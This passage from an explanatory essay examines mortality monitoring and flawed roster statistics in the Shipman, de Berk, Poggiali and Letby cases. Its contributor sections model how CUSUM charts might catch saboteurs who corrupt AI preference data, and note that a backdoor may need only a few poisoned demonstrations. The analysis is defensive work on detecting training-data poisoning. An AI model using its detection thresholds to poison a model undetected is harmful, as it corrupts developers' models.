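A pilot in Northern Ireland monitored whole practices instead of individual doctors. It flagged a practice if its deaths over five years were more than three standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would put about one practice in 740 over that threshold, but the pilot flagged 15.8%. Nearly half of the practices had looked unusual before the pilot adjusted death rates for age, sex and social conditions. Investigators attributed all the high rates that remained after adjustment to differences between patients that the adjustment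 had missed. The pilot included no known murderer, so it couldn't show whether the method would catch one.

### When the doctor can move

In 2004, British patients began to register with a practice instead of an individual doctor, so the Imperial team's better results no longer apply. For whole practices, the team estimated a detection rate of only 41% to 75% after seven years.

Seven years may also be too long to follow the same group of doctors. In Northern Ireland, 22.5% of practices merged or split within five years and dropped out of the monitoring. In Scotland, 40% of practices gained or lost at least one doctor within three years. Shipman left a seven-doctor practice in the early 1990s, apparently after nearly being caught.

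Researchers in Scotland therefore limited a 2008 simulation to three years. They created 75 imaginary practices, each with 5,400 patients, and gave them death rates that varied as much as the adjusted rates of real Scottish practices. They then added five or ten murders a year to one practice and checked whether three kinds of chart would detect them. CUSUM charts did best, but they reliably detected the murders more than half the time only when there were ten a year. They also produced false alarms at more than 15% of practices.

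The main obstacle was probably the large differences among honest practices, not chance. An imaginary practice had about 16 expected deaths a year outside hospitals and other institutions, or 49 in three years. If chance were the only source of variation, 30 extra deaths would be more than four standard deviations above that and would easily stand out. With the differences among practices included, they didn't stand out reliably.

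The researchers concluded that monitoring might, at best, catch a very prolific killer after every other safeguard had failed. They did not consider a system effective if it needs 30 murders to raise an alarm. Even an alarm rate of a few per cent could require 40 detailed investigations a year in Scotland, and people who had dealt with many false alarms might ignore a real one. The researchers recommended examining individual deaths more closely, through better death certification and a stronger coroner system.

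### The case for screening anyway

Defenders of monitoring accept that most alarms will be false. Spiegelhalter and Best describe the charts as a "screening tool" and think a signal should lead to a cautious, multi-stage inquiry into why a death rate is high. Thomas quotes similar advice from the Imperial team, that monitoring should be a starting point for "an audit and learning opportunity, rather than recrimination".

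If an alarm only leads someone to ask whether a doctor looks after a care home, 32 false alarms in seven years are a small burden. The charts may also reveal dangerous incompetence, which is presumably more common than murder and which perhaps nobody has tried to hide.

An inquiry into poor care needs to work differently from an inquiry into possible murder. Doctors are more likely to help improve care if the process is open and doesn't threaten them. A murder inquiry has to be confidential so that it doesn't prejudice a police investigation. It can also do great harm to an innocent person, and clusters of deaths have helped to convict innocent nurses. A hospital that tells its staff an inquiry is for learning while secretly looking for a killer will probably lose their trust.

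### Monitoring since Shipman

English hospitals have mostly adopted systems that look for unsafe care and monitor institutions rather than individuals. Since 2007, Imperial College has sent hospitals monthly alerts, based on CUSUM charts, about high death rates in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* credits these alerts with a critical role in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which revealed severe failings in emergency care. According to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, the public inquiry that followed recommended that every hospital trust have real-time information on deaths and quality of care.

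England introduced its Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) in 2025, with advice from Spiegelhalter. It counts stillbirths at term and deaths within 28 days among babies born at term, since poor care during labour is more often a factor in these than in the deaths of premature babies. NHS England's *Annex 4* gives the formula, which is the calculation above on a different scale. Each period adds the number of deaths minus a constant k, where E is again the expected number:

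k = (2E − E) / (ln 2E − ln E) = E / 0.693

If E is 10, k is 14.43, the same break-even point as before. Maternity units have far fewer deaths. For a unit with three expected deaths a year, E is 0.25 a month, so k is 0.36. A month with no deaths subtracts 0.36 from the total, and a month with one death adds 0.64.

Crossing a lower line triggers an amber signal, and crossing a higher one triggers a red. After either signal, senior staff must check the safety of care on the labour ward within eight working days. If the signal is red, someone from outside the hospital trust reviews the check. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) adds that executives must discuss any problems at public board meetings.

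MOSS doesn't adjust for ethnicity, deprivation or congenital anomalies. NHS England's *Annex 5* argues that adjusting for ethnicity and deprivation could hide real problems, and accepts that centres which treat babies with serious heart conditions may trigger more signals. Not adjusting seems reasonable when a signal leads to a check of a whole ward, but it would be unfair to an individual midwife who worked at a specialist centre.

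The official explanation of the signals is the prosecutor's fallacy. NHS England says an amber signal means there is a 95% chance that the increase in deaths is real. The figure comes from an average run length of 20, which means that a unit with a normal death rate will go about 20 monthly results, on average, before its first amber signal. If one unit in a hundred has become less safe and the chart detects it, while 5% of the others produce a signal by chance, only about one signal in six is real.

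Digital Health's *NHS maternity dashboard launched to prevent tragedies* reports that, on past data, MOSS would have signalled at units in East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, all of which had serious incidents. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many safe units would also have signalled. In April 2026, a board paper from East Kent Hospitals (2026) reported a further amber signal alongside a rise in stillbirths, four of which occurred in January. With numbers that small, only examining the individual cases can show whether care was to blame.

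The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45*, part of its September 2026 report on events at the Countess of Chester Hospital, recommends that hospital boards have effective monitoring of all deaths of babies and children in place by March 2027. It also recommends that every hospital with a neonatal unit appoint someone trained to interpret the data and able to discuss it with doctors.

### From deaths to ratings

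This kind of monitoring needs outcomes that can be counted, attributed to one person, and compared with a fair expectation. Contributors' work meets some of these requirements better than a family doctor's record does, and others worse.

| Requirement | Family doctors' deaths | Preference comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes can be counted | Yes | Only with a trusted reference answer | Only after someone judges each one |
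| Outcomes belong to one person | No longer, in Britain | Yes | Usually, unless reviewers rewrite them |
| There is a fair expectation | Partly | Partly, and best when tasks are assigned at random | Rarely |

A developer can assign comparisons to contributors at random, which is an advantage because no health service would assign patients to family doctors that way. A contributor then gets an unusually difficult set only by chance. Random assignment doesn't help with specialists, who have to receive specialist questions, with demonstrations when contributors choose their own subjects, or with honest differences of opinion. The nearest equivalent to a patient's death is harmful behaviour by the finished model, but that depends on many people's work, and tracing it to one of them is a separate problem.

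Where reference answers exist, a developer could use a CUSUM chart. Suppose again that honest contributors disagree with the reference 27% of the time, and that a saboteur who reverses half of their choices disagrees 50% of the time. Each disagreement adds 0.62, the logarithm of 0.50 / 0.27, to a contributor's running total, and each agreement subtracts 0.38. The saboteur's total rises by about 0.12 per comparison on average, so it crosses an alarm line at 12 after about 100 comparisons, which is less than two days' work at 60 comparisons a day. An honest contributor would set off a false alarm only about once in 1.5 million comparisons. If 10,000 people worked at that rate and the developer checked every comparison, there would be a false alarm every two or three days.

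No medical chart comes close to this, but the calculation treats all honest contributors as alike. The total tends to rise for anyone who disagrees with the reference more than 38% of the time, whatever the reason. If the nurse who rejects reassuring medical answers disagreed half the time, she would set off the alarm as quickly as the saboteur. A saboteur who reversed only 5% of their choices would disagree 29.3% of the time, so their total would keep falling back to zero.

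Contributors can also move more easily than doctors. Katya's first project at Mercor ended within days. If a thousand people split 100,000 comparisons equally, each makes 100, which is about how many it would take for the chart to catch someone who reversed half of their choices. A contributor who joins another project or supplier starts again at zero unless the companies share records. Sharing records would make saboteurs easier to track, but a false alarm would also stay on an innocent worker's record from job to job.

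Honest people adapt to monitoring too. A medical practice can lower its measured death rate by refusing to register patients from nursing homes, which is bad for those patients. A contributor whose pay depends on a chart has a similar reason to avoid disputed questions.

Shipman probably had no idea that anyone might chart his patients' deaths. A future murderer would know of the risk, as would a saboteur who had heard that the developer checks agreement. Some would give up, and others would do less harm to avoid notice. This deterrent effect is little comfort in medicine, because a cautious killer would still murder patients. It is more useful with comparisons, because a cautious saboteur may never corrupt enough of them to change a finished model. It is much less useful with demonstrations, because a backdoor may need so few bad examples that even a cautious saboteur could supply them.

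## How did a calculation help convict an innocent nurse?

Nobody charted the deaths of Shipman's patients while he was killing them, but a Dutch hospital did notice a cluster of emergencies around one of its nurses, Lucia de Berk. An expert calculated that chance could not explain the cluster. De Berk was convicted of murders that never took place and spent six years in prison.

### From one death to a life sentence

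A six-month-old girl with several genetic disorders died at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague on 4 September 2001, while de Berk was on duty. *Lying Statistics Damn Nurse Lucia de B*, by the statistician Gill (2006), describes what happened next and warns that parts of the story are disputed. The hospital first recorded the death as natural. But staff had been gossiping about de Berk's clothing, her past and the emergencies on her shifts, and after the death one of them went to a paediatrician. By the next afternoon the doctors considered the death unnatural and the hospital had told the police. Within days, de Berk's name was linked to 30 incidents at several hospitals, although some of these links later turned out to be wrong, for example because she had been on holiday. The hospital's director also obtained an amateur calculation that put the chance of her innocence at one in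 seven billion.

In March 2003, a court in The Hague convicted de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders, acquitted her of 11 other charges and sentenced her to life in prison. STAtOR's *Statistiek in de rechtszaal* (2004), a special issue of a Dutch statistics magazine, reports that the main evidence came from toxicologists and that statistics played a supporting role. The statistical evidence was a calculation by Henk Elffers, a legal psychologist trained in statistics. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) quotes the court as concluding from this calculation that it was "extremely improbable" that de Berk was present at all the incidents by coincidence. Two of these researchers had testified for the defence.

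### Dealing out incidents at random

Elffers counted an incident whenever a patient needed resuscitation, whether or not it succeeded. He had records from the ward where the girl died and from two wards at the Red Cross Hospital, where de Berk had worked in 1997.

| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
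| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents on de Berk's shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

He argued in *Distribution of incidents of resuscitation and death in the Juliana Kinderziekenhuis* (Elffers, 2002) that no two hospitals have the same patients or quality of care, so he did not compare these wards with similar ones elsewhere. He took the number of incidents on each ward as given and examined only how the incidents were distributed among the shifts.

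For the children's hospital, imagine an urn with 1,029 balls, one for each shift. Eight are black, for the shifts with an incident, and the rest are white. De Berk's shifts are 142 balls drawn blindly from the urn. On average she would draw about one black ball. The chance that she draws all eight is

(142/1,029) × (141/1,028) × … × (135/1,022) = about 1 in 9 million

Elffers knew that he was examining de Berk because of these same incidents. To allow for this, he asked how likely it was that any of the ward's 27 nurses would have such a record, and multiplied the result by 27. That gave about 1 in 335,000. For the Red Cross wards he used the same method without this correction, because de Berk was already a suspect. The chance of five or more incidents on ward 42 was about 1 in 14, and the chance of an incident on her single shift on ward 41 was 1 in 73. In *Elaborated analysis* (Elffers,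 2002), he multiplied the three:

(1/335,000) × (1/14) × (1/73) = about 1 in 342 million

Elffers did not claim that this proved murder. His first report listed five other possible explanations for the connection. De Berk might often have worked with a colleague who caused the incidents, or worked many nights, when staff are slower to notice an emergency. She might have been a poor nurse, or have volunteered for the most difficult patients. Or someone with a grudge might have been trying to discredit her.

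### Multiplying the wards

Each of Elffers's three results is a p-value, but the product of several p-values is not a p-value. Every p-value is at most 1, so the product shrinks as wards are added, even if the nurse's record on them is ordinary.

Suppose a nurse has worked on 20 wards, and that on each of them chance would produce a record at least as bad as hers half the time. Her p-value is 0.5 on every ward, which is as unremarkable as a result can be. Multiplied together, they give

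0.5²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. But if we multiply 20 p-values produced by chance alone, the product will be that small about 93% of the time. Elffers's method would therefore make almost any innocent nurse look guilty if she changed wards often enough. He even wrote that adding four other incidents, for which he lacked data, could only make the probability smaller.

The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a standard correction. If three independent p-values multiply to x, and L is the natural logarithm of 1/x, then chance produces a product of x or less with probability

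x × (1 + L + L²/2)

For de Berk, L is 19.7 and the corrected probability is about 1 in 1.6 million. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2022), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, say that Fisher's method would have given 1 in 1,000, but that doesn't follow from the three figures Elffers reported. Elffers's multiplication exaggerated the result by a factor of about 200. That is a serious error, but the other errors mattered more. Correcting this one would hardly have helped de Berk, because 1 in 1.6 million sounds nearly as damning.

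### Treating all nurses as alike

In the urn model, every shift has the same chance of an incident and every innocent nurse has the same chance of being there. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong question both assumptions in *Elementary Statistics on Trial*. More patients may get into difficulty at night or at weekends, and nurses don't share those shifts equally. Some nurses are qualified to care for sicker patients. The same patient can also deteriorate and need resuscitating more than once, so a nurse who works several days in a row may be present for several incidents with a single cause.

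Nurses also influence what counts as an incident, because an incident starts when a nurse calls a doctor, and some nurses call sooner than others. Medical specialists told Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong that nurses were interchangeable in this respect, but nursing staff strongly disagreed. De Berk's shifts may also have been harder than average because, according to Gill, a supervisor who already suspected her deliberately gave her a difficult shift to see what would happen.

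To allow for such differences, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong gave each nurse an individual rate of incidents. They assumed that these rates follow an exponential distribution, in which many nurses have low rates and a few have very high ones. If m is the number of incidents that an average nurse would meet in 201 shifts, the chance of meeting 14 or more becomes

(m / (1 + m))¹⁴

They put m at 3.18, which gives 1 in 46. Their data listed 336 shifts for one ward instead of 366. Another version of the article, *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (2010), corrects m to 3.13 and the result to 1 in 49. If 27 innocent nurses each worked 201 such shifts, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of them had a record as bad as de Berk's.

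This variation is quite large, though they call it modest. In their model, if you pick two nurses at random, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least twice the other's rate, and an 18% chance that one has at least ten times the other's rate. Nobody had measured how much real nurses differ, and the result of the calculation depends heavily on it.

| Spread of innocent nurses' rates (standard deviation) | Chance of 14 or more incidents |
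|---|---|
| None | 1 in 180,000 |
| Half the average rate | 1 in 720 |
| Equal to the average rate | 1 in 49 |

The last row is the published model, and the other two apply the same approach with less variation. So neither 1 in 46 nor 1 in 342 million is the true probability. But the table shows that a court could not know whether de Berk's record was astonishing or merely unusual without knowing how much innocent nurses differ. The extra variation between nurses is overdispersion, which also led the Shipman charts to flag doctors whose patients lived in care homes.

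### Deciding what counted after suspicion had fallen

The calculation also assumed that the eight incidents at the children's hospital were the only ones. The hospital had no formal definition of an incident, and people compiled the list partly from memory when they already knew whom the police suspected. According to Gill, the specialist who classified the events knew which nurse had been on duty, and one specialist said that a particular death was suspicious only because de Berk had been there. Another event counted as an incident until it turned out that she had been on holiday, and was then reclassified as normal.

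If an emergency counts as an incident only when de Berk is present, the table will show her present at every incident, whatever she did. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong calculated how the result for the children's hospital would change if the list had missed a few incidents during the 887 shifts she did not work. The last column below shows their figures after Elffers's correction for 27 nurses.

| Incidents missed | Chance for de Berk | Chance for any of 27 nurses |
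|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 335,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 42,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 70 |

Eight forgotten incidents would mean errors in less than 1% of those shifts, but would reduce the evidence from overwhelming to weak.

The charges also affected the count. Elffers's first report included two more deaths on de Berk's shifts, one in each hospital, and reached a probability of less than 1 in 6 billion. The prosecution didn't charge her with those deaths, so Elffers redid the calculation with the two shifts counted as uneventful. This made the result about twenty times less extreme, although the events on the wards were the same.

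### Using the same incidents twice

The hospital suspected de Berk because of the incidents on her shifts, and Elffers then used the same incidents to test her. He tried to correct for this by multiplying his result by 27, the number of nurses. Meester and colleagues object that he could have chosen to count every nurse in the hospital or the country instead, because a cluster on any other ward could have started an inquiry just as easily. If 100,000 nurses were in a similar position, multiplying by 100,000 instead of 27 would give a probability of 1 in 90.

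The correction would have been reasonable if the hospital had first established that the ward had too many incidents, then looked for a nurse connected with them. Elffers wrongly assumed this. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong report that the ward had had even more incidents two years earlier, when it had a different name, and that the hospital's director did not tell the investigators. The prosecution therefore used the same events to show both that someone was killing children and that de Berk was the killer.

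A simple remedy is to leave out the data that raised the suspicion. Meester and colleagues kept only the Red Cross wards, used a corrected count of three shifts on ward 41, and combined the wards properly. They found a probability of 0.022, or 1 in 45. Elffers had said he would reject chance only if the probability was below 1 in 1,000, so this result was not significant by his standard. Meester and colleagues admit that it "still leaves one uneasy", but it is weak evidence of a connection, which could have an innocent cause.

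### The appeal removes the number

In June 2004, an appeal court convicted de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders, more than the first court had. It said that statistical calculation had played no part in its verdict, but Gill, Fenton and Lagnado argue that the coincidence remained central. The judges believed toxicology proved one poisoning, and then accepted weaker evidence for the other cases, partly because so many unexplained emergencies on one nurse's shifts seemed too unlikely to be chance. Some medical experts had called an event inexplicable because de Berk was present.

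This made the reasoning harder to challenge. The defence could attack Elffers's multiplication or his assumption that nurses are alike, because he had written them down. The judges' belief that it could not be a coincidence depended on similar assumptions that nobody had stated.

The conviction eventually failed because of the toxicology. The philosopher Ton Derksen and his sister Metta de Noo, a doctor, went back to the medical records and campaigned for a review. Dutch law required a new fact to reopen a closed case, and a better statistical argument would probably not have qualified. Skipr's *chronologisch overzicht zaak lucia de b* records that a review committee recommended reopening the case in October 2007, because scientists disagreed about whether anyone had poisoned one of the babies. The supposed poison was digoxin, a heart medicine that doctors had previously given the child.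 Its concentration in the blood can rise after death. De Berk left prison in April 2008, and the Supreme Court ordered a retrial that October.

By March 2010, the prosecution was asking for an acquittal, as DutchNews' *Nurse Lucia de B not guilty says prosecution* (2010) reported. The court in Arnhem acquitted her in April and found no evidence of a crime in any of the ten cases, according to RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010). The judges praised the nurses, including de Berk, for their efforts to save patients and blamed medical errors for some of the deaths. The Independent's *Apology for nurse jailed for murdering seven patients* reported that the attorney general said he had apologised to her, and that prosecutors had acted in good faith but relied on experts who proved mistaken.

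### Jane Bolding and one in 100 trillion

Two decades earlier, a more extreme number had not been enough to convict an American nurse. Prosecutors accused Jane Bolding, who worked in the intensive care unit of a Maryland hospital, of killing patients with injections of potassium chloride. Green and colleagues report that she had been the primary nurse for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. Epidemiologists from the US Centers for Disease Control calculated that her patients were 47.5 times as likely to have a cardiac arrest as other nurses' patients. One of them testified that the odds of so many arrests happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion.

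The prosecution had little other evidence. Bolding had reportedly confessed to two killings during a 23-hour interrogation, but the judge excluded the confession because the police had illegally coerced it. Nobody had seen her inject potassium chloride. The patients' potassium levels were high, but doctors could not tell whether poisoning had killed them. The judge, who decided the case in 1988 without a jury, ruled that the prosecution had at most placed her "at the scene of the offenses" and found no link between her presence and a criminal act.

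This reasoning holds even if the calculation is correct, because odds of 100 trillion to one against chance would not show what Bolding did. She might have had the sickest patients, or someone else might have been responsible, and the verdict left the cause of the cardiac arrests unexplained. Dutch judges had also shown caution before de Berk's trial. In 2001, according to STAtOR, a court in Haarlem acquitted a nursery worker of trying to kill six children, although the prosecution had used her work roster against her. In de Berk's case, the court thought toxicology provided the evidence of an act that was missing from Bolding's case, but it was wrong about the toxicology.

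### What each side says about roster evidence

Elffers defended a limited role for the statistician in a STAtOR article whose title translates as "Honoured court, it was no coincidence. The rest is up to you." The prosecution had asked whether the pattern could be due to chance, and he had answered that question. He thought that it was not his job to give a probability that de Berk was guilty, and that no such probability existed, since she had either done it or not. The judges had to combine his answer with the other evidence.

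His method has a practical advantage. It needs no estimate of how many incidents are normal, so the two sides have fewer numbers to argue about. Meester and colleagues acknowledge this, and they think the cluster at the children's hospital was surprising enough to justify an investigation. They object that the method addresses a narrower question than the court supposed. It can be used to reject the idea that incidents were spread among shifts at random, like balls drawn from an urn, but real incidents would not be spread that way even on a ward where everyone was innocent.

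The judges kept asking the defence experts for a better number, and the experts replied that no single best one existed. Gill considers this a tactical mistake. He believes they would have been more effective if they had corrected Elffers's calculation and presented a much larger probability, even though that figure would still have rested on doubtful data.

The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to weigh all the evidence with Bayes' rule. He assumed prior odds of 1 in 100,000 that de Berk was a murderer and gave each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio.

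| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| She never confessed | 0.5 |
| Two patients had toxic substances in their blood | 50 |
| 14 incidents occurred on her shifts | 7,000 |
| Her diary mentioned giving in to a "compulsion" | 5 |

Multiplying these by the prior odds gives odds of 8.75 to 1, or a probability of guilt of about 90%, which de Vos considered too low for a conviction. Meester and colleagues reply that he had taken the numbers "out of thin air", and that nobody knows how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Both criticisms are fair, but his calculation still shows how much depended on the toxicology. If we change its ratio from 50 to 1, so that it favors neither guilt nor innocence, the probability of guilt falls to 15%. If we also do this for the diary, because de Berk said the compulsion she wrote about was reading tarot cards for patients, the probability falls to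 about 3%. Elffers's figure of 1 in 342 million would not have changed when the medical evidence collapsed.

Both sides agree that an unusual roster can justify an investigation but cannot prove murder by itself. They disagree about whether ruling out chance helps a court that doesn't know how likely the innocent explanations are. The critics have the better argument, because the judges in 2003 went straight from calling coincidence improbable to finding a "connection" between de Berk's presence and the incidents. The word "connection" can easily suggest a cause.

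### When contributors' tasks differ

A developer that screens its contributors could repeat Elffers's mistake by assuming that everyone receives equally difficult tasks. Suppose 40 people each complete 500 of a project's 20,000 tasks, and reviewers find serious errors in 400 tasks, or 2%. A nurse who works on the project would be expected to have about 10 tasks with serious errors, but she has 30. If errors fell among tasks at random, the chance of her having at least 30 would be about 1 in 10 million. Multiplying by 40, because the developer checked everyone, raises this only to about 1 in 250,000.

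Now suppose that a tenth of the tasks are difficult medical questions. People make serious errors on 11% of these and on 1% of the rest, which gives the same 2% overall. The company sends medical questions to people with medical training, so these questions make up half of the nurse's work. She should expect 27.5 errors on her 250 medical questions and 2.5 on her other 250 tasks, a total of 30, so her record is average for the work she was given.

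The developer can avoid this by calculating an expected number of errors for each kind of task and adding them up, or by comparing people who did the same tasks. Either is easier than adjusting for differences between patients, because the developer can give one task to several people. But someone has to decide which tasks are difficult, and should do so before knowing who is under suspicion. If reviewers call a task easy because the nurse got it wrong, the adjustment will count against her. The reviewers also have to look equally hard for errors in everyone's work. If they search the nurse's 500 tasks more closely than the other 19,500, they will find errors at a higher rate in hers even if her work is no worse.

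## How does suspicion distort the evidence that is then collected?

Suspicion of one person can affect which events reviewers count, how they classify unclear ones and which explanations occur to them. They may examine a suspected nurse's work more closely than everyone else's without realising it. In their report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green and colleagues used two invented hospital wards to work out how much difference this can make.

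### An innocent nurse and a sixfold risk

The first ward treats 1,000 patients a year, and about 10% of them usually die. One year the death rate doubles for ordinary reasons, such as sicker patients or the loss of experienced staff. A new nurse started just before the increase, and colleagues have noticed her joking when patients die. She has harmed nobody. The hospital's managers ask experts to pick out the suspicious deaths, meaning those that could have been homicide.

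Suppose that 100 patients died in the year before the nurse arrived and 200 in the year after, and that unbiased experts would call 10% of the deaths in each year suspicious. They would find 10 suspicious deaths before she arrived and 20 after. But if the experts know which deaths occurred after she arrived, they might call 15% of those suspicious and only 5% of the earlier ones.

| | Year before | Year after | Increase |
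|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Deaths | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| Suspicious deaths, unbiased experts | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| Suspicious deaths, biased experts | 5 | 30 | 6 times |

The apparent increase is the real one multiplied by the experts' bias:

(200 / 100) × (15% / 5%) = 2 × 3 = 6

Even if deaths had not risen, these experts would have found three times as many suspicious deaths after the nurse arrived. The bias would be hard to notice from the total, because the biased experts call 35 deaths suspicious, compared with 30 for the unbiased experts.

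Green and colleagues calculate that chance would produce the biased result about once in 150 times (p = 0.0068) and the unbiased result more than half the time (p = 0.59). These figures understate the problem because they compare only the share of deaths that the experts called suspicious (5 in 100 against 30 in 200 for the biased experts), which leaves out the doubling of deaths. Counting suspicious deaths per patient, as the sixfold figure does, gives probabilities of about 1 in 21 for the unbiased experts and 1 in 100,000 for the biased ones.

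The 5% and 15% are assumptions, but careful experts could end up with rates like these. An expert who is unsure about a death may report it if the suspect was on duty, for fear of missing a victim. The same expert may leave a similar death unreported if another nurse was on duty, for fear of casting suspicion on someone innocent.

Experimental evidence also suggests that such details affect experts. Green and colleagues describe a study by Dror and others, who gave forensic pathologists the autopsy findings of an imaginary child. The pathologists were more likely to call the death a homicide if told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if told that the child was white and in a grandmother's care. Some commentators replied that a pathologist should consider who was looking after a child. But if a nurse's presence helps make a death suspicious, the list of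 suspicious deaths becomes circular evidence against her, as the list of incidents did in de Berk's case.

### Mornings

In the second example, the problem is the nurse's working hours. There are 16 suspicious deaths over 45 shifts, and the nurse works most mornings. The last column below shows how many deaths we would expect if deaths depended only on the time of day.

| | Shifts | Suspicious deaths | Expected from time of day |
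|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, nurse on duty | 8 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Other times, nurse on duty | 7 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Morning, nurse off duty | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Other times, nurse off duty | 28 | 4 | 5.6 |

There were 10 deaths in the nurse's 15 shifts and 6 in the other 30, so the rate was more than three times as high when she was on duty. The p-value is 0.017, which most researchers would call statistically significant. But there were 0.9 deaths per morning shift and only 0.2 per shift at other times, whoever was working. Given the times she worked, we would expect 8.6 deaths on her shifts, so 10 is not surprising. Green and colleagues tested whether adding the nurse's presence to a model based on time of day improved its fit to the deaths, and the p-value for the nurse rose to 0.378.

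They then added a little bias by supposing that the experts call two more deaths suspicious on the nurse's shifts and two fewer on the others, which keeps the total at 16. With 12 suspicious deaths on her shifts, the p-value falls to 0.031 with the adjustment for time of day and to 0.0007 without it. Four changed judgements are enough to make an unremarkable record look incriminating, and a few mistakes in the duty records could do the same.

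However, the adjusted result doesn't show that the nurse is innocent. The ward had only two mornings without her, too few to separate her effect from the effect of the time of day.

### Daniela Poggiali

The time of day mattered in a real case in Italy. Prosecutors accused Daniela Poggiali, a nurse in the town of Lugo, of killing a patient, Rosa Calderoni, in April 2014 by injecting her with potassium chloride. Two expert witnesses compared death rates on the ward and found a significantly higher rate when Poggiali was present. They said chance could not explain the difference and suggested that she was a serial killer.

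A court sentenced Poggiali to life in prison for Calderoni's murder. In December 2020, after a separate trial, she received a 30-year sentence for the murder of Massimo Montanari, a 95-year-old patient who had died a month before Calderoni. Montanari had once employed Poggiali's partner, and someone had overheard Poggiali in a heated argument with Montanari five years before his death. The rest of the case depended mainly on the same two experts' statistics.

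A team of statisticians, two of whom also worked on the Royal Statistical Society's report, re-examined the evidence. According to the hospital's records, most deaths occurred in the morning, when more nurses work than in the afternoon or at night. A full-time nurse therefore works many of her hours when patients are most likely to die. Green and colleagues conclude that most full-time, fully qualified nurses on such a ward will see a higher death rate when they are present than when they are absent. Conscientious nurses may look even worse because they check their patients more often, which makes them more likely to find a death during their own shift than to leave it for the next one.

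The chemical evidence had a different flaw. After a person dies, potassium builds up in the fluid of the eye. A pathologist used earlier studies to predict the level in Calderoni's eye from the time since her death, and the measured level was higher. But the people in those studies were not comparable with her, and the pathologist gave no margin of error. Suppose natural deaths produce an average reading of 10 after a certain number of hours, with a standard deviation of 2. About one natural death in 15 would still give a reading of 13 or higher. According to Green and colleagues, a correct analysis put the incriminating result within the margin of error.

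An appeal court in Bologna acquitted Poggiali of both killings in October 2021. The two kinds of evidence had probably made each other look stronger, since a high potassium reading seems more suspicious if the nurse's patients often die, and the deaths seem more suspicious if one patient may have been poisoned. Richard Gill, a statistician on the team, said in Leiden University's *‘In a normal murder case, you actually have a body’* (2023) that when investigators have only a suspicious cluster of deaths, they may assume there is a murderer and focus selectively on evidence that supports the assumption.

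### Lucy Letby

People have raised similar concerns about Lucy Letby, a British neonatal nurse, but her convictions stand. She is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital. In 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected her two attempts to challenge her convictions, according to BBC News' *Lucy Letby inquiry report publication pushed back* (2025).

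Much of the statistical criticism concerns a chart that prosecutors showed to the jury. It listed the incidents in the case and the nurses on duty for each, and only Letby was marked as present for all of them. The statistician John O'Quigley told The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, that the chart showed only that when Letby was on duty, she was on duty. The magazine also quoted Phil Hammond, a doctor who writes for Private Eye, who reported that at least 35 deaths or non-fatal collapses should have been in the chart for it to be statistically robust, and asked why babies had collapsed when Letby was not there.

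Others hold that the case rested on different evidence. The prosecution relied on medical experts' explanations of how the babies came to harm, notes Letby had written, and blood tests. Hammond acknowledges in *The Lessons of the Lucy Letby Case* that the jury first convicted Letby, unanimously, of attempting to murder two babies with insulin. The body releases C-peptide when it makes its own insulin, so the prosecution argued that very high insulin with little C-peptide could only mean that someone had given the babies insulin. Critics dispute this reading, and Hammond thinks their challenge may provide the new evidence needed to send the case back to the Court of Appeal.

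The chart's value as evidence depends on how people chose the incidents. If experts had identified deliberate harm in every case without knowing who was on duty, one nurse's presence at all of them would be strong evidence against her. But if her presence influenced which incidents went on the list, that selection would partly explain why her column is full. The medical evidence therefore matters both in its own right and to each side's argument about the chart.

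The Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined how the hospital responded to the deaths, did not aim to resolve this dispute. The Justice Gap's *Thirlwall inquiry dismisses ‘uninformed’ questioning of Letby’s conviction* reports that the judge in charge said it was not for her to review the convictions and that the Court of Appeal had already done so. The Royal Statistical Society had urged the inquiry to consider statistical evidence. But according to a correction in its *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case*, the inquiry planned to ask whether people should have raised concerns about hospital data sooner, not how trials use statistics.

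In its September 2026 report, the inquiry blamed a "complete failure at all levels" to protect the babies (CBS News, *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*, 2026). It concluded that some babies would have lived if managers had acted sooner (Stockwell, *Questions swirl over child killer Lucy Letby’s case*, 2026). Because the inquiry took the convictions as its starting point, its findings can't show whether those convictions are sound. If they are, the findings show how much harm can follow when an organisation is slow to act on a justified suspicion.

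That question is now before the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can refer a case to the Court of Appeal. Its *Chair’s statement on Lucy Letby application review* says it received a preliminary application in February 2025 and further material throughout the year. In July 2026, the Commission directed the Metropolitan Police to investigate one aspect of the original case. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reported in December that officers were understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence at the trial.

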